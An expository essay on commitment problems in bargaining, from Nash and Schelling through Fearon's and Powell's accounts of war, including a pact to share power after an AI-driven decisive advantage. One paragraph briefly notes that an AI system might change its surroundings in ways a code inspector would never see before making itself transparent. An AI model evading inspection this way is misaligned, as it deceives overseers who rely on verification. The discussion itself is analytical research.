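# Commitment problems in repeated bargaining over the future

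## Bargaining and the assumption of binding agreements

A commitment problem arises when parties cannot reach or keep an agreement they all prefer to no agreement, because at least one will later want to break it and the others foresee this. Lenders and borrowers face this problem, as do governments negotiating a ceasefire. It is especially hard to avoid in bargains about the future, because by the time a party must perform, it may have become stronger or better informed, or its goals may have changed.

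Bargaining theory started with the easier question of how two parties would divide a gain if each could count on the other's word. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties, such as two trading nations or an employer and a union, who can both gain by cooperating in several ways. A party's outside option, also called the disagreement point, is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement or their agreement breaks down. The surplus is what the parties get together from an agreement, minus the sum of their outside options. Each party wants more of the surplus, which would leave less for the other. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why this leaves the outcome open. Both sides prefer any split of the surplus to no deal, so whatever split they consider, at least one of them would have settled for less, and the other knows it.

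### The Nash solution, worked through

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and asked which outcomes met them, rather than modeling offers and counteroffers. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) restates these as four conditions. First, the outcome does not depend on the scale used to express a party's utility (a numerical measure of its preferences). Second, no other available outcome is better for both parties. Third, removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. Fourth, a symmetrical situation has a symmetrical outcome.

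Only one rule satisfies all four: choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares and d₁ and d₂ the outside options, measured in utility, the rule is

maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

The proof sets both outside options at zero and scales the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product of utilities becomes the point (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could toss a weighted coin between that point and (1, 1), and some weightings would give a product above 1. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side on the line where the utilities sum to 2. Inside that square, symmetry and efficiency pick (1, 1). The parties chose none of the options added to form the square, so (1, 1) remains the solution when those options are removed.

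When the parties bargain over something finely divisible that they value in proportion to its amount, such as money, the rule gives each the same gain. Suppose two agents divide 100 units and their outside options are 20 and 10. The surplus is 100 − 30 = 70, so each gains 35 and the shares are 55 and 45. The product of the gains is 35 × 35 = 1,225, and moving one unit to the first agent lowers it to 36 × 34 = 1,224.

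Suppose the agreement now covers two rounds, each with 100 units to divide, and gives the first agent 55 and the second agent 45 in each round. By the second round, the first agent has found a better alternative, which raises its outside option to 60 and reduces the surplus to 30. Applying the same rule again would give the first agent 60 + 15 = 75 and the second agent 10 + 15 = 25. The first agent would therefore gain 20 units by reopening the bargain.

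The first agent's threat to leave is credible because it would get 60 by leaving and only 55 by keeping the agreement. If its outside option had risen only to 50, the formula would still give a new split of 70 and 30, but the second agent could hold out for the old terms, since the first agent would lose 5 by leaving.

Changing the formula would not remove the problem. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, and other solutions are possible. But under any rule that gives a party more for a better outside option, that party will be tempted to reopen the bargain when its outside option improves.

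### What the solution takes for granted

The 1950 paper's analysis ends when two rational parties settle on the solution. Nash (1953) made the premise explicit in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, where the parties agree on a joint plan, "an agreement that should be assumed to be enforceable". Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and non-cooperative if they cannot. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten, credited Nash with this distinction. As an answer to a cooperative question, 55 and 45 in both rounds is sound. The premise rules out the move the first agent would like to make in the second round.

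Theorists took some time to treat the assumption of binding agreements as a problem. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) traces the change to Schelling, whose work led Selten to remark in 1964 that the cooperative approach had assumed away problems of commitment. Nash had already suggested modelling negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game, but by Harsanyi's account, the field turned towards such models only in the 1970s.

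So far the example shows only a transfer of 20 units from one agent to the other. Waste arises when the second agent anticipates this transfer. Suppose it must spend 60 units on preparations before the first round. Under the promised terms it would net 45 + 45 − 60 = 30, more than the 20 it can get from its outside option over two rounds. Under the terms it expects, it would net only 45 + 25 − 60 = 10, so it declines. The first agent then gets 20 + 60 = 80 from its own outside options, instead of the 110 it would have received if the agreement had been kept. Both agents end up with less than they would have had under the original agreement, which both preferred.

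An extra payment of slightly more than 10 units in the first round would save this deal. But in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell studies cases in which power shifts so fast that nothing the parties can hand over today makes up for it.

### The self-enforcement condition

If nobody enforces an agreement, the parties' own interests have to hold it together. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the test for a single party: it stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. The self-enforcement condition extends the test to everyone and to every date. At every point where a party could break the agreement, keeping it must be worth at least as much to that party as breaking it:

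value of keeping ≥ value of breaking, for each party at each such point.

It helps to separate the present from the future. Let g be what a party gains in the current round by breaking the agreement, and let L be what the breach costs it from the next round on, valued as of that round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the party gives to a payoff one round away relative to the same payoff now. The condition becomes

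g ≤ δL.

In the example, g is 20. No third round follows, so L is zero and the condition fails. If more rounds followed and δ were 0.9, the first agent would benefit from keeping its word only if breaking it meant losing at least 22.2 units from the next round on.

The condition is stricter than it may look. Over the two rounds together, the agreement is very good for the first agent, at 110 against 80, but this does not help enforce it in the second round, when the agent already has the benefits of the first. Nor can anyone add to L by awarding damages. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes such arrangements as ones in which no third party decides whether a violation has occurred, and the injured side can only end the relationship.

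Sometimes only one side is free to break an agreement. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed a sequence of agreements in which a principal can commit to the current agreement but an agent can renege on it. In every efficient self-enforcing sequence, the terms move after a finite number of dates to those that are best for the agent. The prospect of these terms gives the agent a reason not to renege in the meantime.

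### Reasoning back from the last round

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats or promises that a player would have no interest in carrying out if the occasion arose. In *Award ceremony speech*, given for the 1994 prize, Mäler called these threats and promises empty and credited Selten with a way to exclude them. Selten's requirement, subgame perfection, is that the strategies form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could remain to be played, including parts the players never expect to reach. In a game with a known end, one can check this by working backwards from what each player would do in the last round.

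In Myerson's example, two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive, and they play twice. If both are friendly they get 30 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. The first player promises to be friendly in the second round if the second player is friendly in the first, and threatens to be aggressive otherwise. If the second player believed this, she would be friendly in the first round, because that would lower her payoff by 20 in that round but raise it by 30 in the next. But in the second round the first player gets 20 more from being aggressive whatever she does, so the promise is not credible. She knows this, and both players are aggressive from the start.

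The result changes if the last round is a different game, in which two friendly players get 50 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a player who is aggressive towards a friendly one gets 40. Each player now does best by matching the other, so both can credibly promise to be friendly in the last round if both showed restraint in the first, and aggressive otherwise. Restraint earns a player 30 more in the last round, while abandoning it would gain 20 in the first, so the arrangement holds for any discount factor above 2/3.

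A final round therefore prevents agents from sustaining a non-binding agreement only if self-interest allows just one outcome in that round, regardless of what happened earlier. This is true of the two agents dividing 100 units. The first agent will reject 55 once its outside option is worth 60, however the second agent has behaved.

### Gaining by giving up an option

Schelling treated the power to bind oneself as an asset. In his best-known illustration, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Merely announcing a limit of $16,000 convinces nobody, so he makes an irrevocable, enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claimed limit true, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

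The tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet. If the seller has meanwhile made a similar commitment to $19,000, there is no sale. The seller can also look for the third party and offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, so the bet binds firmly only if the third party is hard to reach.

A promise works on the same principle, except that the commitment is to the other party in the bargain. Schelling points to the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. Lawsuits are unwelcome, but without that liability nobody would lend to a corporation or sign a contract with it. A contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to strike a bargain, even if he is sincere.

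The first agent in the worked example is in the contractor's position and would benefit from a commitment device, which is anything that prevents or penalizes breaking an agreement. It could stake 25 units, which it would lose if it departed from the agreed shares. Reopening the bargain would then bring it 75 − 25 = 50, and leaving would bring 60 − 25 = 35, both below 55. The second agent could therefore safely spend its 60 units on preparations, and the first agent, by limiting its own options, would end up with 110 instead of 80.

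### Ways for an agreement to fail

Reneging means breaking an agreement without the other party's consent, as when the first agent takes its 60 units in the second round and leaves. Renegotiation means replacing an agreement with another that all parties accept at the time. If the two agents discover a use for the resource that yields 120 units, and both agree to split them 65 and 55, they have renegotiated.

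The first agent's demand for 75 is harder to classify. The second agent will consent to 25 because it would otherwise get 10, so this also counts as renegotiation under the definition. But the threat to renege produced that consent. A useful test is what happens if the second agent refuses. It would still have its 45 after refusing a share in the 120 units, whereas refusing the demand for 75 would end the old agreement.

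Renegotiation can do damage even when both sides freely want it. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, both parties would like to cancel it, because carrying it out would hurt both and achieve nothing. A party that expects the threat to be cancelled has less reason to fear it.

Parties sometimes fail to keep an agreement without being tempted to break it. A supplier whose warehouse has burned down cannot deliver, however large the penalty. An outsider may find this hard to distinguish from reneging. Schelling notes that a promise is often about effort, but the other party sees only results, which also depend on many other things. In Telser's self-enforcing agreements, nobody decides whether a failure was deliberate, so an accidental one can end the relationship just as surely.

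An agent changes its mind when its aims or judgement shift, so that it would now choose differently from the same options. The first agent in the example did not change its mind. It wanted as many units as it could get in both rounds, and only its opportunities changed. An agent that does change its mind may still keep its word, but a stake of 25 units restrains it only if it still cares about units, and whoever designed the penalty had to base it on the agent's earlier preferences.

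### Whose trust

When an agent makes a promise, both the agent and the other party need to trust that the agent will later keep it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, and allows that the agent's model of itself may also be wrong. Others may not share an agent's accurate view of itself, or the agent's view may be wrong even though others share it. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who searches desperately for a way to bind himself to silence. Even if the prisoner knows for certain that he would keep quiet, this doesn't help him unless the kidnapper believes it. A buyer has the opposite problem if the seller believes his bluster but he suspects he will weaken at the negotiating table,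 and the $5,000 bet then helps him hold firm.

Both questions are especially pressing for AI systems. An operator can copy a system, train it further or replace it with a successor, so the system that has to keep a promise may not share the aims of the one that made it, and several copies may each have a claim to be the one that made it. The same features might also allow new kinds of commitment. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could bind themselves through further training or by handing later decisions to a suitably designed successor, and that others could verify the commitment with interpretability tools, which reveal something of a model's internal workings. Leskelä is more doubtful about inspection. Systems built by present methods may remain as opaque to one another as human brains are, and before rebuilding itself to be transparent, a system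 could change something in its surroundings that an inspector of its code would never see.

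## Agreements made before the outcome is known

When the two agents divided 100 units, there was a surplus in both rounds, and the first agent wanted new terms because its position had improved. Some agreements produce a surplus only while nobody knows whose position will improve. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract made before they know whether lightning will strike the house. After a strike, no insurer will sell the policy, and after a year without storms, the homeowner would rather have the premium back.

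Economists call a judgement made before the uncertainty is resolved ex ante, and one made afterwards ex post. Insurance, bets and pacts to share power can be good for everyone ex ante, but ex post somebody has to give something up, and the parties know this when they agree. Whoever has to give something up no longer has a selfish reason to want the agreement, because they now know the outcome, though their preferences haven't changed.

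### A bet over a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, regardless of colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

They could have the robot cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or they could have it give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By her own beliefs, Alice then expects

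0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and Bob expects the same by his. Both prefer the bet. It takes a strong disagreement to make it attractive, because half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one, so each of them must be more than two-thirds sure of being right.

The bet is also Pareto-optimal, which means no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. A 1955 theorem by Harsanyi suggests a simple way to program a robot with such a policy. If the parties agree on the probabilities, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, so they only need to bargain over the weights.

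For Alice and Bob this doesn't work. Give Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. When the robot sees the cake, its options score as follows:

- the whole cake to Alice: 30r
- half each: 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20
- the whole cake to Bob: 30(1 − r)

None of these scores depends on whether the cake is red or green. If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake. If r is below 1/3, Bob gets it all, and in between they get half each. At exactly 1/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. No fixed weight gives both of them 27.

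### Weights that move with the evidence

Critch and Russell's theorem gives the form that a Pareto-optimal policy must take when beliefs differ. For some pair of starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent must at every step choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ is the probability that the first party's original beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, given the agent's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first party would now expect from the action, given its updated beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for the second party. Over time, the agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and drop out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

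Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If the cake is green, the two whole-cake scores swap. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet.

The proof uses the parties' ability to mix policies by tossing a coin at the start. This makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations, as judged at the start. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if it believed that one hidden coin, weighted w₁ to w₂, had settled both whether the world works as Alice thinks or as Bob thinks and whose utility to serve. As observations came in, it would update its belief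 about the coin by Bayes' rule, which gives the factors P₁ and P₂.

The hidden coin is only a device for the proof, but the policy behaves as if the coin were real. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) points out that the machine increasingly relies on the better forecaster's predictions and also gives more weight to that party's interests. He interprets this as the machine settling a bet at every step.

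Such bets can compound quickly. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each observation in a series and Bob gives 0.5, the ratio of her weight to his grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, and by more than sixfold after ten observations. Bob could lose most of his influence over a machine he half owns because his forecasts were slightly worse than hers.

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch notes that serving only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, and that the theorem does not account for what the parties would get without a deal. The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Alice thinks Bob has seen evidence that she hasn't, she should change her estimate or offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information. Critch adds that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

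### When the loser can reopen the division

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing under the agreement, so he would gain 20 by renegotiating and getting half. He has a fair chance of succeeding, since both can now see the colour and have nothing left to bet on. If each can stop the other from eating the cake, both outside options are zero, and Nash's rule selects the even split because 20 × 20 is greater than 30 × 0.

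If the cake is green, Alice will reopen the division instead. Each of them therefore expects half a cake whatever its colour, and the value of the agreement falls from 27 to 20. If reopening succeeds with probability q, the agreement is worth 27 − 7q to each of them, so even partial enforcement preserves some of the gain.

Things are worse if only Bob can reopen the division. By Alice's beliefs, the bet is then worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 to her, so she does better by insisting on an even split from the start. Bob gets 20 instead of 27 because he can back out. He is in the same position as Schelling's contractor with no assets.

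Critch and Russell suggest that contracts with explicit bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They also note that people usually keep some control over a system after building it, which their model leaves out.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

In a pact to share risk, the party that was lucky pays, rather than the party that was wrong, as in a bet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this kind of pact to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI progress. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance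 to take 5,000 each.

Forethought assumes that each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble is worth

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,

which is the utility of 100 units for certain. The pact offers 5,000, with a utility of about 3.70. Each side would accept anything over 100, which leaves a surplus of 10,000 − 200 = 9,800 units.

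The surplus shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer:

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Least the stronger side accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | none |

Both sides should therefore expect to lose by waiting. If the odds are even today and next year's news will move them to 90–10 in either direction, the surplus will fall to 6,016. Forethought shows that the expected surplus falls from any starting odds, because an unbiased forecast does not change on average, and a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. The side that is ahead may still prefer to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share now out of the surplus that delay would destroy.

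Suppose the two sides have signed the pact and the United States learns that it has won. If it breaks the pact, its resources double from 5,000 to 10,000 and its utility rises from 3.70 to 4.00, while China's utility falls from 3.70 to 0. If both sides foresaw this, the pact would be worth no more to them than the original gamble, which is equivalent to 100 units for each side.

The winner's gain of 0.30 is small compared with the loser's loss, because the risk aversion that made the pact attractive also makes the second 5,000 units worth much less than the first. A penalty of half the winner's 10,000 units or a modest risk of failure would cancel the gain. If breaking the pact means returning to the race at the current odds, a side does better to keep its 5,000 units unless its chance of winning is above about 92.5%, so the pact in this model needs no enforcement below that point.

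By the time a state breaks the agreement, there may be nobody left who can penalize it. Forethought observes that sanctions and reputational damage matter little if breaking the agreement lets the state dominate everyone who might impose them. It is somewhat optimistic that the two sides could find a substitute, such as growing at the same pace while monitoring each other, or jointly building an enforcer. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its present situation, would share the resources even without such a substitute.

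### Deals about the size of the pie and about moral questions

Forethought describes two other kinds of deal that parties can make only while they are uncertain. One concerns how large total resources will be. Suppose Annie and Bob will have either 100 units each or 10 units each, with equal probability. Annie values resources in proportion to their amount, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she agrees to give him 8 if they are scarce. The deal raises Annie's expected holdings from 55 to 66 units. Bob originally valued his gamble as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units or so, and the deal raises that to about 35.5. But if resources are scarce, Annie must give up 8 of her 10 units.

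The other kind depends on the answer to a moral or theoretical question. Ava thinks her resources would do 100 times as much good if a certain moral theory is correct, and she and Ben both give the theory a 10% chance of being correct. Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units whatever the answer. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it is not. Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4.

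They need an arbiter to settle the deal, and Forethought suggests an AI model that both trust, with the wording of the question fixed in advance. Ben would be very tempted to renege, because he signed for an expected gain of 0.4 units and owes everything he has if the theory is shown to be right.

### Whether gains from disagreement count

The cake bet depends entirely on the parties disagreeing about the odds, which none of Forethought's deals requires. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that gains that depend on such disagreement should be treated differently from gains that don't. In one of their examples, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3, so each expects to come away with $1.33.

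Ann and Bill's agreement is mathematically the same as two people swapping an apple for a banana because each prefers the other's fruit. But tastes cannot be mistaken, so there is no reason to talk either person out of the fruit swap, whereas Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil. Philippe Mongin called agreements like theirs "spurious unanimity", because people reach the same conclusion only through incompatible beliefs.

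Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the usual standard. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The parties do not have to hold that belief. In one example, a founder gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and sells half the profit to an investor who gives it 30%. The sale counts as an improvement because both would also want it if they shared her estimate, and it moves risk from someone who dislikes it to someone who does not mind it.

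The cake bet fails the test because no shared probability of red makes both Alice and Bob better off than an even split. If both gave red a probability of p, the bet would be worth 30p to her and 30(1 − p) to him. These values sum to 30, while the even split gives them 20 each, so at least one of them must do worse by betting. The pact to share power passes because both sides gain from it at even odds. Reneging on the bet and taking half a cake each is therefore a loss for both only by beliefs that cannot both be right, whereas the collapse of the pact is a loss for both by odds on which they agree.

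Disagreement about who is likely to win can also prevent agreements that would pass the test. Two powers that were each 95% sure of winning would both refuse an even split, although both would prefer it if they agreed on the first power's chance of winning and put it anywhere between about 7.5% and 92.5%.

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) sees no good reason to stop two consenting adults from betting if they know that they disagree, still want to bet and harm nobody else. He regards beliefs, like tastes, as part of a person's preferences, and points out that choices alone cannot separate the two. Suppose Alice thought red and green equally likely but valued red cake at 1.8 times the usual amount and green cake at 0.2 times. The bet would be worth 0.5 × 54 = 27 to her and the even split 20, as before. If Bob had the mirror image of these tastes, this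 pair would make all the same choices as the original pair, but their bet would pass the test.

Gilboa and colleagues accept that one can coherently treat probabilities as mere parts of a formula that represents choices, but reply that people don't do so in practice. Someone planning to retire to Greenland might ask an expert how warm it will be there, but not how warm they ought to like it. This seems right, and in the cake example the colour will show that one party was badly misled. That gives an observer a reason to discount the expected gains, but not necessarily a reason to forbid the bet.

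Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, show that such a test is hard to turn into a consistent rule. They require a regulator to approve any beneficial trade among people with the same beliefs, any combination of separate trades of this sort, and each part of any combination it approves. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade the parties want.

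Suppose Ann trades with Cai, who shares her forecast and needs insurance against cheap oil, while Bill trades with Djal, who shares his forecast and needs insurance against expensive oil. The regulator approves both trades, and so approves the combination. But everyone ends up with the same holdings as if Ann had bet with Bill and Cai had traded with Djal, so the regulator must approve Ann and Bill's bet as well. The combination would fail the no-betting test, even though everyone in it trades only with someone who shares their forecast. This is a serious objection to using the test on a whole market, but it has less force in a bargain between two parties, where there are no third parties like Cai and Djal.

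Gilboa and colleagues concede another weakness of the test, which is that its result can depend on which possibilities are listed. Alice and Bob could make their bet pass by adding a clause that gives each of them a whole cake if the cake is blue, which both consider impossible. The bet would pass because both would want the contract if they shared a firm belief that the cake was blue. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test that closes this loophole by requiring that everyone gain according to each party's actual beliefs. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue instead that the original test may be too narrow for people who do not hold exact probabilities. People negotiating over the distant future are unlikely to hold exact probabilities.

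Duffie's defence applies better to Alice and Bob than to states, because he sets aside harm to third parties, and a wager between great powers over future resources would affect almost everyone. Gilboa and colleagues also find the case for restricting bets strongest where institutions manage other people's money, as pension funds do. The same reasoning applies to a government that bets its citizens' share of the future on its own forecast.

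## Agreements undone by shifts in bargaining power

The pact to share power was attractive because neither side knew who would win. In other cases, both sides know that one of them will soon be stronger. The weakening side must then either accept the terms the other will offer later or use its own strength while it lasts. Political scientists developed this theory to explain wars, but it applies wherever a party can impose an outcome, though it loses something by doing so.

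### Why costly conflict needs explaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides value. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. In his example, two parties can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

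Suppose the prize is worth 1, the first side wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c₁ and c₂. Both prefer peace if the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Uneven odds shift this range but don't eliminate it. A side with a 90% chance of winning can expect a large share, but its strength doesn't explain why it would have to fight for it.

Fearon assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. He allows that an indivisible prize, such as a throne with two claimants, could in principle lead to war, though money or concessions elsewhere can usually compensate the claimant who gives it up. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the claimants could still avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots with the same odds that fighting would give them. But the loser of the draw could still fight, much as Bob could reopen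 the division after seeing a red cake. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

### The promise a rising side cannot make

Fearon argues that parties can fail to reach a better bargain because a party cannot commit itself now to leave its future strength unused. In his model, a rising state makes a demand in every period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later period.

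From the second period on, the rising state will demand so much that the declining state only just prefers peace to war. It could promise to ask for less, but it would have no reason to keep the promise, and both states know this. The most it can do to avert an attack is to let the declining state have everything in the first period. The declining state will fight anyway if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

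where c is its own cost of fighting. War is then the only way it can turn its present strength into a lasting share.

Neither state has to be mistaken or unusually aggressive for this to happen. The declining state may not expect to be attacked, but it fights to avoid the worse peace it would later have to accept. Fearon adds that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state could not impose those terms, and the declining state would have no reason to fight in the first period.

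Fearon sees this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but he thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push further whatever its broader aims. He doesn't claim that Germany's fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but the fear made them more willing to risk a war.

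### Conflict caused by private information

Two sides can also fight because they disagree about who would win, like the two powers that would refuse an even split because each was 95% sure of winning. Fearon argues that fully rational parties would disagree like this only if they had different information, which raises the question of why they don't share it.

He answers that each side gains by appearing stronger or more determined than it is, so the other has little reason to believe what it says. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere claims about the army's quality, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

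A reliable way to share information would help in such cases, but not when a declining state already knows how much weaker it will become. Powell points out that in the standard models of private information, a state that knew what its rival would accept would always offer it, since avoiding war leaves more to divide. He thinks these models fit the 1930s badly. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became surer what kind of adversary it faced and less willing to accommodate him.

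Long civil wars also suggest that private information does not fully explain war. Powell cites Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, by which time both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength. Even so, he calls the shift of attention towards commitment problems a research "bet" based on limited evidence. Private information may explain why many wars start, even if they continue for another reason.

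### When no division works

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics, and expressed it as a general condition. Two parties divide a flow of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use force to secure an expected share of the flow, but force destroys some of it. Let F be what the declining side can secure by fighting now, R what the rising side can secure by fighting next round, and T the present value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining must break down if

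F + δR > T.

Suppose there is one unit to divide in each round and δ is 0.9. The total is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Fighting destroys a tenth of it, so the winner gets 9. If the declining side's chance of winning is 0.8 now and will be 0.3 from the next round on, it can secure 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 by fighting now. The rising side will be able to secure 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 next round, which is worth 5.67 today. The sum is

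7.2 + 5.67 = 12.87,

which is more than 10, so no credible division can satisfy both sides.

At best, the rising side can give up the whole unit in the current round, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less than 6.3 from the next round on. That leaves at most 3.7 for the declining side, worth 3.33 today. The whole offer is therefore worth 4.33 to the declining side, which can get 7.2 by fighting.

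If the declining side's chance falls only to 0.7, the rising side will be able to secure 2.7 next round, worth 2.43 today. The sum is

7.2 + 2.43 = 9.63,

which leaves room for a bargain. For example, the declining side could take the whole unit in the first round and 0.7 units in every later round. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to it, slightly more than fighting now. The rising side would get 3 from the second round on, compared with 2.7 from fighting.

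Whether the parties reach this bargain can depend on who makes the offers. If the rising side makes every demand, as in Fearon's model, it will push the declining side down to the 6.3 it could get by fighting in the second round. Accepting the first-round unit would then be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.67, so the declining side would fight. A credible bargain exists below Powell's threshold, but the parties still need to divide the surplus in a way that gives the declining side enough of it.

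The condition can also be stated by comparing the shift in power with the surplus from peace, which is 1 because fighting would destroy 1 unit in all. The rising side could secure 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 by fighting now. With the large shift, the discounted value of what it can secure next round is 5.67, an increase of 3.87, far more than the surplus. With the small shift, the increase is 0.63, less than the surplus.

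More destructive fighting therefore makes bargaining easier. Even the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 would leave room for a deal if fighting destroyed just over 30% of the total. Patience makes bargaining harder. With a discount factor of 0.9, breakdown is certain if the declining side's chance of winning drops by more than about 15 percentage points in one round, and as the discount factor approaches 1, the limit falls to about 11 points. A patient party cares more about what it will lose later and less about the one round in which the rising side can give it everything.

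If nothing changes from round to round, the condition can never hold, because the two sides cannot together secure more than the total available. For example, at constant odds of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum would be only 7.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 8.82.

### Temporary strength and striking first

The declining side may be a normally weak party that is briefly strong. In a model of civil war that Powell discusses, a temporarily weak government wants to keep a rebel group from fighting by making concessions. One round of concessions is not enough, and the government will probably be strong again by the next round, when it will have no reason to continue them. The rebels therefore fight while they can. In a model of coups by Acemoglu and Robinson, a rich elite overthrows a democratic government during an economic crisis for the same reason, because the promise of low taxes would not outlast the crisis.

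Bargaining can itself shift power if there is a large advantage in striking first. Suppose two evenly matched parties each win with probability 0.6 if they attack first, and fighting destroys a tenth of the total. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the total to each, and no split can give both that much. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.55, it would be worth 49.5%, and an even split would be stable. Powell explains this with the same condition, since a party that chooses to bargain gives its rival a chance to attack first.

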